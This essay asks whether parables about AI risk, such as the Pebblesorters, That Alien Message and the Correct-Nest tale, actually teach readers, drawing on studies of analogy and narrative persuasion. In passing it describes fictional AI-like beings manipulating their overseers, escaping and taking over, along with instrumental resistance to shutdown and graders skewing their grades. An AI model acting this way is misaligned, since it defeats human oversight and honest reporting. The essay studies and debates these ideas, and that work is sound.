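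Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, found that students who read two stories were more likely to apply their shared lesson to a new problem if they had compared the stories. Of the students who read the stories about the general and the fire chief and wrote down how they were similar, 47% solved the tumour problem without a hint, compared with 16% of those who read and summarised both stories but didn't compare them.

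Even this advantage was easily lost. In a second experiment, students compared two such stories, then spent about half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire. Only 11% of them solved the tumour problem before a hint, about the same as you would expect with no story. A hint raised the total to 71%, so they hadn't forgotten the stories. Among students who waited a week, 7% solved it before the hint, and the total after it was 47%. Most people who read a parable will need its lesson more than half an hour later, when there may be nobody to remind them of it.

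Catrambone and Holyoak eventually got students to use the stories without a hint, even after a week and in a different setting. To do this, they had to use three stories instead of two, ask detailed questions that directed students to the important parts, and reword the tumour problem to emphasise what it shared with the stories. A teacher could do all this in a lesson, but readers of a short story on a blog don't get this help unless its author adds the questions.

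Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) say that comparing examples is the best-established way to get people to apply a structure to new cases. For Yudkowsky's argument, the second example could be the paperclip maximizer. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that makes heaps of 91 have different makers and products, but both understand what people want and still do something else. A reader who had to explain what the two machines have in common would have a fair chance of stating the orthogonality thesis without having seen the term.

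### When the comparison is a bad one

People can complete the first three steps and still reach a false conclusion. Gick and Holyoak gave ten students a version of the fortress story in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them then suggested cutting a path to the tumour or putting a tube through the stomach wall, although the problem stated that surgery was impossible. Half or nearly half of the other students also suggested surgery, and many of those who did had doubts about it. They could have doubts because the restriction was printed in the problem, whereas a reader who has never studied AI has no such text to check a parable against.

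A successful comparison can also keep people from thinking of other ideas. In an experiment with 143 students, 28% of those who read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read the fortress story. A vivid parable about AI may likewise limit the other ways its readers think about the subject.

The clearest public argument over whether one of Yudkowsky's parables fits AI concerns *That Alien Message*. In 2024, a user called Writer posted an animated adaptation, also titled *That Alien Message*, to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing as much good as possible. In the story, a world of unusually clever humans notices the stars flickering in a code. Over centuries they work out that slow-witted beings in a five-dimensional universe are simulating them and trying to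 teach them the word "rock". The humans think so fast that a million years for them is about three hours for the beings. They learn to manipulate the beings, escape, and take over.

The humans in this story stand for AI, and the beings stand for us. This makes the second step harder than it is with pebbles, because a viewer will naturally assume the humans in the story stand for humans and see an adventure in which our side wins.

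The commenter titotal called the story "a really fun short story, and a really bad analogy for AI risk." The people in the story can use a whole universe for computing and for experiments in physics, titotal argued, but a real AI has only whatever we give it. Humanity as a whole would have more computing power than an AI until the AI had taken over part of the world. Getting that far is much of the difficulty, so the story misleads by giving its heroes thousands of years to prepare. Titotal also argued that no one could deduce how a five-dimensional creature reproduces by watching it touch a rock, because too many explanations would fit.

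titotal's other objection was that the beings in the story have never met anyone like these humans before. A real superintelligence would come after many weaker AIs and exist alongside others, so people would be more likely to get a warning. In titotal's version, the first message from the stars isn't "rock" but a threat to delete the whole universe, because the last people the beings contacted had caused deaths by interfering with their internet.

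Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the parable was a poor analogy but thought it was a "semi-reasonable intuition pump", meaning a story that makes a conclusion easier to feel. The conclusion here was that AIs far more capable than humans would threaten our existence if they had the wrong goals and nobody had taken other serious precautions.

The two positions are compatible because titotal's objections are about how an AI would gain the upper hand and whether we would see it coming, while Greenblatt assumes that it is already far ahead of us and asks what would happen then. A story must closely resemble the real case to show that an outcome is likely, but a loose resemblance can be enough to show that it is possible. Viewers who don't know which of these the story is meant to show may take it as a forecast.

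Another commenter, mako yass, argued that no analogy is strong enough to reason from. In mako yass's view, good reasoners use stories to improve a general model and then apply the model, instead of picking from "a little bag of stories" the one that looks most like the present. If Gentner is right about memory, people who pick a story this way will often pick the wrong one.

The researcher Matthew Barnett made a fuller case in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). He accepts that analogies can help to explain an idea, but he objects to people using them as arguments. He also objects that an analogy can make its author seem to have a detailed and credible model of how AI will behave, when nobody has one. People can also easily choose a comparison that suits their conclusion. Comparing AI to an alien species, for example, emphasises that it is strange and powerful, but leaves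 out that AI systems learn from human writing and that people build them to do human jobs. Someone who chose a comparison to fit those facts would expect a much friendlier machine.

This objection applies to reassuring stories too. The Pebblesorters reason by analogy when they expect a machine to improve as their civilisation has. Yudkowsky can reply that his parable only illustrates an argument he has made elsewhere, which is true for a reader of the whole series, but a newcomer reads the parable without that argument.

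### Pebbles and language models

The Pebblesorters throw algorithms together at random, but today's leading AI systems grew out of language models. These are trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including people's judgements about right and wrong. Their makers then train them further to give answers that people approve of. A Pebblesorter language model would have been trained on centuries of argument about heaps. It could presumably identify "But… 13!" as the right reply to someone who favours 91, and might well be able to explain why.

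Some people therefore see language models as a counterexample to the story, because the models seem to fit Unknown's prediction that an AI able to talk with people would have a morality like ours. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett made a narrower argument. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already judge outcomes much as people do, and he took this as evidence that describing human values to a machine is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected.

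Yudkowsky answered that getting human values into an AI's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences. He had never doubted that a superintelligence, like Biko's machine, would understand what its makers want.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different steps. Language models are evidence against the claim that an AI's makers can't write down the right goal. A model that judges outcomes as people do is itself a rough description of human values, and its makers could use it to train another AI. But language models don't refute the claim that a machine can know what its makers want without wanting the same thing. A model can predict what a murderer would say as well as it can predict what a kind person would say, so predicting a value can't be the same as holding it.

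The further training might make a model care about human values, or it might teach the model to care about approval, or about something else that happened to go with approval during training. The model's answers to moral questions can't settle which, because all three kinds of model would give good answers. Its behavior when it has something to gain and thinks nobody is checking would be better evidence. The pebble story doesn't help here, because no one in it trains a machine, and Biko gives his a formula instead. The story can show that an intelligent machine might have a worthless goal, but not how likely modern training is to produce such a machine.

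A newcomer can't tell from the story whether the random algorithms matter. Seeing why they might requires knowing how people build AI, and seeing why they might not requires knowing the difference between what a model predicts and what it pursues. The students in Gentner and colleagues' study were good judges of which stories matched because they could read both. Newcomers can read only the one about pebbles, so even if they understand it, they have to take its resemblance to AI on trust. That is a reason for them to treat its conclusion as tentative, and for the author to tell them where the resemblance ends.

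## When a story persuades without explaining

Someone who takes a parable's resemblance to AI on trust may still finish it more worried about AI. A reader can believe a conclusion without understanding the argument for it, or the reverse. The person who argued in 2013 that rational Pebblesorters would give up sorting understood the orthogonality thesis and rejected it. Another reader could finish the story convinced that superintelligence is dangerous because clever machines turn evil. That reader would agree with Yudkowsky about the danger but misunderstand what he thinks causes it.

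These readers would respond differently to new developments. If a company released an AI with excellent manners, the reader who fears evil machines would have a reason to relax, while a reader who understood why Biko's machine keeps its goal would ask what those manners show about the AI's goal.

### Absorption and arguing back

Psychologists call being absorbed in a story "transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a state in which attention, mental images and feelings focus on the events of the story. The reader becomes less aware of their surroundings and of some of what they know about the real world. Weighing an argument is nearly the opposite, because the reader keeps comparing the text with their own knowledge and opinions.

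Green and Brock suggest that readers absorbed in a story are less likely to dispute what it implies. They rely partly on a theory that people believe what they read by default and must make an effort to disbelieve it. A vivid story may also affect people somewhat like first-hand experience, and readers who grow fond of a character may be influenced by what that character thinks or goes through.

To test this, they used a true story adapted from a bestseller about how people die. A psychiatric patient stabs a little girl called Katie to death at a shopping mall. After reading it, 97 students gave their opinions on related subjects and answered 15 questions about how absorbed they had been, such as whether their minds had wandered. The more absorbed students thought that stabbings were more common. They also tended to want tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference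 could have been due to chance. Across the first three experiments, the more absorbed readers' estimates of violence were higher by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation. (This compares them with less absorbed readers of the same story, so it doesn't measure the effect of reading it.)

Green and Brock checked whether people who already feared violence found the story more gripping. The opinions that 50 students had given five to nine weeks earlier didn't predict how absorbed they became. In a later experiment, instructions that made readers less absorbed also made them agree less with what the story implied.

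One killing is almost no evidence of how often people get stabbed, and the book's author described it to explain what happens to a dying body, not to argue anything about crime. Students were equally absorbed and drew much the same conclusions whether they thought they were reading a newspaper report or a short story from a fiction magazine. Calling a story a parable may therefore do little to stop people from treating it as a report.

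The pebble story is probably less absorbing than a story about a murder. Green and Brock wrote another version of the mall story, in which Katie gets the giggles when a clown blows bubbles. On a scale from 15 to 105, readers' average absorption was 74 for the murder version and 62 for this one. The Pebblesorters' quarrels are funny, and none of the characters appears long enough for readers to grow fond of them. Newcomers may find it especially hard to become absorbed in the pebble story. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity's reunion, and those who already knew something about the story's themes were more absorbed in it.

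But newcomers may be easier to persuade once a story does reach them. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment's story, the writer waited 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In another's, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's day. Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same subject, the writers felt that the risk was closer to their own lives, by 0.36 of a standard deviation for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Their support for doing something about it rose by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

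The effect on support for science funding was 0.32 among people who knew little about the subject and close to zero among everyone else. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that attitudes were more strongly related to how close the risk felt than to absorption in the story, although this was only a correlation. A parable about a species that piles up pebbles also does little to make the risk feel close. A story about the reader's own job or family would make it feel closer, and could do so without explaining anything about AI goals.

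### Picking up facts from fiction

Readers also learn claims from stories, including false claims. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing information about the real world, then tested their general knowledge. Readers relied on the stories for their answers even when the stories contradicted fairly well-known facts.

Warning readers that a story may contain errors doesn't help much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006), students who got this warning relied on the errors just as much as students who didn't. Using stories written for 12-year-olds, which should have left college students with attention to spare for checking, made no difference either. Students relied on the errors less when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still relied on them to some extent.

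A newcomer to the pebble story could likewise conclude that researchers build AI from random algorithms, or that they write its goal into the code as a formula. Yudkowsky didn't intend either as a description of how AI is built in 2026, but a reader who knows nothing else about AI can't tell which details belong only to the story.

### How long the effect lasts

The best evidence on persistence comes from fiction about climate change. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiment on whether such stories change readers' beliefs. They randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans (Weber, 2024, *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*) to one of three short stories. The first was set in a future Southwest ruined by drought. In the second, a sceptical businessman and a climate scientist talk on a plane while a fellow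 passenger has a heart attack. The third, used for comparison, was unrelated to the environment.

Both climate stories changed readers' views by about the same amount. They became more worried that climate change would harm them and future generations, gave it a higher priority, and expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. Schneider-Mayerson calls the effects small to medium in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*. When the researchers questioned the same people a month later, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Most of the change had gone, though effects too small for the experiment to detect may have survived.

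*Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports slightly longer-lasting effects from an episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary*. The effects on viewers' climate beliefs shrank over time but often remained a week to ten days later. Schneider-Mayerson thinks novels and repeated exposure would have more lasting effects than one short story. This is plausible, but his experiment didn't test it.

These readers had heard about climate change many times, and Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* notes that they all belonged to the groups that researchers class as "Concerned" or "Cautious". The effect of a first encounter with an unfamiliar idea might last longer. Understanding might also outlast the feeling a story produces, because someone who remembers why Biko's machine keeps its goal can work out the conclusion again. The climate researchers measured beliefs and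 worries, so their results can't show whether understanding lasts longer.

A story can also move readers in a direction its author would hate. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed readers of *The Water Knife*, a violent thriller by Paolo Bacigalupi in which American states close their borders to people fleeing drought. Many sympathised with the migrants, as Bacigalupi intended. But one reader, who described himself as very liberal, understood the events and felt the urgency, yet came away afraid of the drought's victims. He thought about what people without clean water would do to him to get his, and wrote, "That thought frightens me."

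### Experiments on messages about AI

Several researchers have tested messages about AI risk, but none seems to have tested a parable. The largest test is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, headlines about AI's benefits, or no headlines.

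The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this reduced concern about present harms, as some critics of talk about extinction have argued. In one experiment, people who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated present harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale, but the result was borderline and the next, larger experiment didn't repeat it. People in every group thought AI more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe. The experiments are useful evidence about the effect of news, but they tested headlines, which give readers a conclusion without a story.

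Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used longer texts. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little or no immediate effect. For comparison, they gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. These readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI. Readers can evidently become more pessimistic about a technology without clearly changing their minds about one of the main ways it might go wrong.

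Hou and colleagues tested comprehension with nine questions, but only to exclude people who hadn't read carefully. They didn't report whether people who understood the articles better changed their minds more.

People who work in the field may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and gave each of them one of four readings at random, including a vivid near-future scenario, an excerpt in which Stuart Russell sets out fears about alignment, and an ordinary news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people continued past the reading into the final third of the survey. Asked what was wrong with their reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

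Field thinks some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as not being switched off. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it could arise because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

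*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey in which newcomers changed their views the most. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book the two wrote together. The event lasted about an hour and included a conversation in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparable rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

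| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This could mean that newcomers learned an argument the others already knew, or that they were less able to see what was wrong with it. The survey results can't show which, because respondents didn't have to explain the argument. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, but people are often confident about things they have misunderstood. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend, and one of the two people reporting the results was the speaker.

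There is decent evidence that a message about AI risk can change what people believe, particularly if they are new to the subject, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone understood a parable.

### Yudkowsky's warning about fiction

Yudkowsky warned against learning about AI from stories ten months before he published his own story about pebbles. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction, and traces the phrase to a 2003 talk by Yudkowsky.

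A novelist chooses events because they make a good story, so they are not a sample of what tends to happen. A novelist also has to pick one outcome, while a forecaster can give one a 30% chance and another 20%. Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea of putting such probabilities in a story by describing a hero who creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. The chosen outcome becomes easy to imagine, and readers mistake that ease for a sign that the outcome is likely. Green and Brock's students did something similar when they judged the frequency of stabbings after reading about one.

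Yudkowsky's defenders can say that he doesn't offer the Pebblesorters as evidence about AI, which would be inconsistent of him, and that a parable only displays the structure of an argument. The Pebblesorters' confident majority claims that any sufficiently intelligent machine must see that heaps of 91 are wrong and stop making them. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every possible machine. Readers can check for themselves that Biko's machine is coherent. If it counts only heaps of 91, it would give a plan to make heaps of 101 a score of zero, whether or not Pebblesorters exist. The story also ends before anyone switches a machine on, so it doesn't present a disaster as though it had happened.

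I find no fault with this defence for a reader who does the checking.

A reader who only laughs at the Pebblesorters hasn't examined Biko's machine, and may become more worried about AI for the same reason that Green and Brock's students became more worried about stabbings. It makes no difference to that reader that the author meant to illustrate a point, not prove it. Defending the parable as an illustration also covers only whether a machine like Biko's is possible, not how often real training produces one.

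### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, sharply criticize Yudkowsky's use of stories in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complain that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction, and that one of the book's three parts is a story about an invented AI called Sable. The chapter with the main argument for expecting AIs to have the wrong goals contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but "effectively zero empirical research". They say the book is hard to answer because it never lays out its premises plainly.

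Barnett and colleagues' second complaint is about testing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendliness is little evidence of its goals, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everybody, but it would be silly to believe in a plot without specific evidence. They also argue that the misbehaviour listed in the book's online appendix, such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", looks human rather than alien. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science.

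Someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several readers objected. One wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another thought the question of whether an AI's preferences are alien was a distraction, since a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. The person who reposted the essay hadn't read the book, but had heard Yudkowsky and Soares on podcasts and wanted more empirical evidence from them too.

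The cookie story is itself a small parable. It shows, without any evidence about real coworkers, that if an explanation fits whatever a person does, nothing the person does can support it. So Barnett and colleagues rely on the same defence as Yudkowsky, and the same limit applies to them. We trust the coworker because we know a great deal about people who bake, but the two sides disagree about whether an AI's friendliness deserves similar trust.

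Their demand for a testable theory is harder to answer. Suppose you think it equally likely that training gives AIs alien goals and that it doesn't. You expect to see a certain kind of misbehaviour 90% of the time if AIs have alien goals and 60% of the time if they don't. Seeing the misbehaviour should raise your confidence in alien goals from 50% to 60%, and not seeing it should lower your confidence to 20%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who counts misbehaviour as evidence of alien goals must count its absence as evidence against them, at least a little. A theory's supporters can meet the demand by saying in advance how likely they think each result is. A parable can't do that for them, because its author decides what happens.

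### Readers who feel manipulated

A story can also fail because a reader notices how it is meant to persuade. Green and Brock found that absorbed readers spotted fewer false notes in the story about the mall. Presumably, a reader who spots a false note also stops being absorbed and starts to argue.

The Pebblesorters themselves may ring false to a newcomer reading the pebble story. Most people who have never thought about AI goals believe, like most of the Pebblesorters, that a very intelligent machine would know better. Yudkowsky gives this view to creatures who have fought a nuclear war over a heap of 1957 pebbles, and no one in the story explains what is wrong with it. A reader who follows the irony realizes that Yudkowsky is mocking their own opinion. They can drop the opinion to avoid looking foolish, in which case they have been persuaded without an explanation, or they can decide that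 he has cheated.

The second reaction is partly fair. The majority's argument has some merit, since education and reflection have led people to give up slavery and other cruelties, but it looks stupid in the story because it is about pebbles. The early commenter who called the story a bit of a straw man made a similar complaint, and the one who called it "sneaky" had noticed that it invites readers to feel superior. Nobody seems to have tested how common these reactions are, or whether background knowledge prevents them. Readers who already know the argument can treat the Pebblesorters as a caricature and supply the missing reasons, so the ridicule probably does them less harm.

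Advice about persuading people can make this worse. Schneider-Mayerson found that climate sceptics rarely pick up climate novels, and suggests that fiction will reach more of them if its publishers don't advertise the subject. An author who wanted only to make people worry about AI might do the same. But the experiments with the fortress and the tumour showed that people who don't know what a story is about have trouble applying its lesson, so hiding the subject would make the story harder to understand. It would also give readers a better reason to feel tricked when they found out.

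Telling readers what the story is for makes it less surprising, but it lets them ask whether real AI works as it does in the story. Readers who still think a superintelligence would know better can say which step of the argument they reject.

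## The same parable rewritten for a general audience

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public whose chapters open with parables. The fifth chapter, "Its Favorite Things", begins with a new version of the pebble story, and this time they explain the parable's purpose right after telling it.

Tom Johnson (2026) retells the parable in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*. Bird-like creatures called the Correct-Nest aliens care deeply about how many stones are in their nests. The right numbers are all prime, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, but the aliens don't think about them mathematically. A correct number just feels right to them, as "2 + 2 = 4" feels right to us, and they don't understand why they care.

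| | *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) | The Correct-Nest parable (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | A species with philosophers, relativists and warring countries | Bird-like aliens |
| What they value | Heaps with a prime number of pebbles | Nests with a prime number of stones |
| Does Yudkowsky name the primes? | No | Yes, in the explanation |
| Main question | Which heaps are correct, and would a clever machine agree? | Would other species want such nests? |
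| Role of AI | The characters are about to build one | The explanation compares AIs to species that don't care about nests |
| Moral | Unstated, behind an ironic ending | Stated directly after the tale |

In the explanation, Yudkowsky and Soares say that most alien species, if they had their way, wouldn't choose a civilisation in which every home contained a large prime number of stones. They think this is as easy to predict as your next lottery ticket losing. In the same way, they argue, most powerful AIs built with anything like today's methods wouldn't choose a future full of happy, free people.

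The birds stand for humans, and the species that don't care about nests stand for AIs. A later passage puts the reader in the AI's place. As Clara Collier quotes it in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, an AI would no more happen to create a future of flourishing people than we would happen to keep "a prime number of stones" in our homes.

Readers of the 2008 story tended to find the heaps pointless, and some concluded that all values are equally arbitrary. The new version makes clever use of that reaction, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to care as little about people as you do about the number of stones in your house. You also don't have to see through any irony or spot the primes, since the argument would work just as well if the birds insisted on blue stones.

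### From one machine to most machines

The moral has changed too. In 2008 Yudkowsky needed only one counterexample to the Pebblesorters' optimism, and Biko's machine provided it. But the moral of the nest story is about what most AIs would want, and one invented species can't establish that. The argument for that claim is that an AI could want a great many things, and very few of them involve happy people.

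A LessWrong reader who said they had no technical knowledge thought this argument "proves too much". The reader agreed that a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but said that doesn't mean people who aim at it will miss. Another reader objected that the argument treats every possible mind as equally likely, as though AI companies picked one at random.

The lottery comparison is open to this objection because nobody can aim a lottery ticket. Almost none of the ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers is your mother's, but she usually answers when you dial hers. Whether AI is more like the lottery or the phone call depends on how well training can aim, which the story about the birds can't show.

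Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the book's online supplement, on a page about why training might not give an AI the goal its makers chose. They imagine training an AI to paint your barn red. The AI might end up caring about red barns, or it might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks from you, or seeing bright colours. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the training doesn't determine which one the AI ends up with. On this view, training an AI is more like trying phone numbers until somebody sounds like your mother than like dialling a number you know.

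The barn story explains more than the bird story, and it is easier to apply because it is already about training an AI. It doesn't show which preferences real training produces, but readers can see from it why a company might aim at one goal and get another, which is the step missing from the counting argument.

### Whether readers saw the point

Johnson is a technical writer who mostly writes about software documentation. He enjoyed the parables and thought the nest story showed that an AI might develop a value as alien to us as arranging stones, then pursue it with "destructive competence". Yudkowsky and Soares would agree with that conclusion, but Johnson treats the birds as the AI, while in their own explanation the birds stand for humans.

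Johnson notes that the birds would consider a wrong number of stones a moral tragedy, while to us they are just stones. He was one step from the authors' comparison, in which a world without people would be a tragedy to us and just a world to an AI. His version keeps the warning about AI but loses the idea that our own values are the peculiar ones. (He also says that some of the review's content is AI-assisted, so the retelling may not be entirely his.)

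Johnson understood the rest of the argument well, explaining, for instance, that an AI wouldn't have to hate humans to use their atoms for something else. But he ended up no more worried about superintelligence than before, partly because you can "twist a story in myriad ways" to prove different things, and partly because the AI tools he uses seem to do only what he asks.

The physician Mark Huntington reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* under the same title in *Family Medicine* (2026), and he mentions the book's fables without complaint. He reports accurately that a superintelligence would have preferences unlike ours and would compete with us for resources without being hostile. He explains this by saying that training rewards efficiency and human values aren't efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar elsewhere in the book, but they use the nests to argue that there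 are so many other things to want. Huntington doesn't discuss the nest story, so he could have reached the right conclusion without its help.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reader with a background in academic social science and national security who knew LessWrong slightly but hadn't thought much about AI risk. The reviewer accepted that AIs would develop strange desires, but was often unsure "how literally" to take the book's analogies.

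One of those analogies compares training an AI to evolution, which gave us a taste for sweetness because sweet foods contained energy. We then invented sucralose, which satisfies that taste without providing energy. The semi-outsider replied that if evolution had a goal, it was for us to reproduce, and too much sugar makes people fat and less fertile, so in a rich country sucralose might bring us closer to that goal. The reviewer knew this wasn't the intended lesson, but complained that analogies "don't tell me where to stop". Stating a moral shows readers where the author stopped the analogy, but they still have to decide whether the author had a good reason to stop there.

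Goodreads reviews of Yudkowsky and Soares's book come closer to showing what ordinary readers thought. About three quarters of its 3,169 ratings are four or five stars. A reviewer called Faith wrote that much of the book was "over my head" but that she "definitely understood the hypothetical scenarios". She also stated the central point, that an AI might have goals that run counter to the ones its creators tried to build in.

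Morgan Blackledge gave the book five stars and called Yudkowsky "very convincing", but described a different danger from the book's. He wrote that advanced AI combined with biological engineering is so destructive that just creating them could threaten our survival. He added that AI uses a lot of energy and water, and that somebody will build it anyway because of capitalism. He never mentioned that an AI might want something its makers didn't intend. He may have understood this and left it out of a jokey review. But if the review fairly reflects what he learned, he is the sort of reader a story can persuade without explaining the danger to him.

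One reader got more out of the tale than a general audience needs to. The day after publication, this reader wrote on Goodreads, "As soon as I saw that the nest had 91 pebbles ..." The book's birds use stones, so the reviewer was probably remembering the Pebblesorters.

### Missing arguments

Several reviewers followed the argument but thought parts of it were missing. Collier calls herself a rationalist and worries about superintelligent AI, and she says the book wasn't written for her. She found it "full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that aren't fully explained." Her main example is fast takeoff, the idea that AI will go from below human ability to far above it very quickly. She thinks the argument depends on this, because otherwise people could learn from their mistakes with weaker AIs. But by her count, the book gives it two sentences in the introduction and doesn't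 defend it. Yudkowsky told her his arguments don't depend on it.

Collier also thought the authors resented having to defend the moral of the nest story. Right after comparing it with stones in our homes, they write that they could end the chapter there, but have found over the decades that people struggle to accept the conclusion. They then answer five objections, including that an AI might trade with us or keep us as pets. The parable probably makes the conclusion feel obvious to people who already accept it, which may be why the authors were tempted to stop. Collier advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead for "the real argument". This may not help as much as she hopes, because people who had read all those posts still disagreed about what he meant by the Pebblesorters.

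The semi-outsider reviewer understood the parables but couldn't find out why an AI would want to survive. If training leaves an AI indifferent to our survival, the reviewer asked, why wouldn't it be just as indifferent to its own? A commenter answered in a few lines that an AI with almost any goal would try to keep running, because it can't achieve the goal if it's shut down. This idea, called instrumental convergence, was also unfamiliar to most of the experts in Field's survey.

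Andrew Miller answered the book with his own parable in Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, where he mentions no background in AI. An adventurer in a ruined vault finds a djinn sealed in a brass vessel. A sage warns her that the djinn would grant her wishes and then kill everyone, because learning to grant them would give it intentions of its own. She asks why it must, since a key opens a lock and water flows downhill without wanting to. The sage says only that the outcome is certain.

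Miller criticizes the book's third chapter, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to solve many kinds of problem will come to want things. Their example is a robotaxi that can find its way around any city. Miller replies that the taxi may avoid a closed road because its design produces that output from that input, just as a chess program's design makes it defend its queen. Since every step of the book's argument has to hold, he thinks this gap is fatal.

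Part of the dispute is about the word "want". In *jdp reviews iabied*, a LessWrong user who has read Yudkowsky's technical work closely complains that the same chapter is one long case for "a behaviorist definition of want", in which wanting something just means acting so as to bring it about. If the chapter does use the word that way, Miller's chess program already wants to win, and it doesn't need feelings to beat you. But Miller also asks why a machine would keep the same goal from one task to the next and protect it from change, and redefining the word doesn't answer that.

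When Miller republished the review in 2026, he added that new evidence had shifted his view. He describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which AI models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, and 3% of the time when told that a good grade would. Miller thinks this isn't yet a goal but is "a gesture toward one". His opinion of the prose didn't change, but the experiment did more to fill the gap he had found than another parable could have.

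### Complaints about style

Miller's sage also interrupts a prophecy of doom to say that the djinn's escape would be "super inconvenient". Miller is making fun of the book's jokey understatement, which he thinks will put off the officials the book is supposed to convince. The jdp review calls the parables themselves "weird and often condescending" and argues that nobody warns people of an urgent threat by starting with "once upon a time". Grace Byron, reviewing the book for *The Washington Post*, found its "absurdist fables too plentiful", according to Book Marks' *5 reviews you need to read this week* (2025). Transformer's *Book Review* supports the book's warning but calls the book a chore to read.

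A reader can make these complaints and still understand the parable. The reviewer who disliked "once upon a time" agrees with most of the book's individual statements and explains them fluently. A newcomer could also love the birds without knowing what they stand for. Style still matters, because somebody who finds a parable childish may not read the explanation.

A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that the parables gave many chapters "a rough start", and that the characters talked oddly because the authors were forcing them to make a point. The reviewer disclosed having written a competing introduction to AI risk. The reviewer's book explains alignment with pizza orders and tidying your room, and risk with food poisoning, on the principle that an author should begin with something nearly everybody has done.

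Familiar examples bring familiar assumptions with them, though they should be easier to follow. A reader who imagines being given the wrong pizza will assume that the person who made it knew roughly what was wanted and meant no harm. The nest story is useful because the reader doesn't share the birds' values. Real cases avoid some of the problems with both kinds of example. The reviewer enjoyed the book's account of leaded gasoline and wanted more like it. The semi-outsider, who found the birds distracting, thought the book was at its best on facts, such as the odd behaviour of language models when given the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". An author can't change a true story as freely as an invented one, but still chooses which true story to tell.

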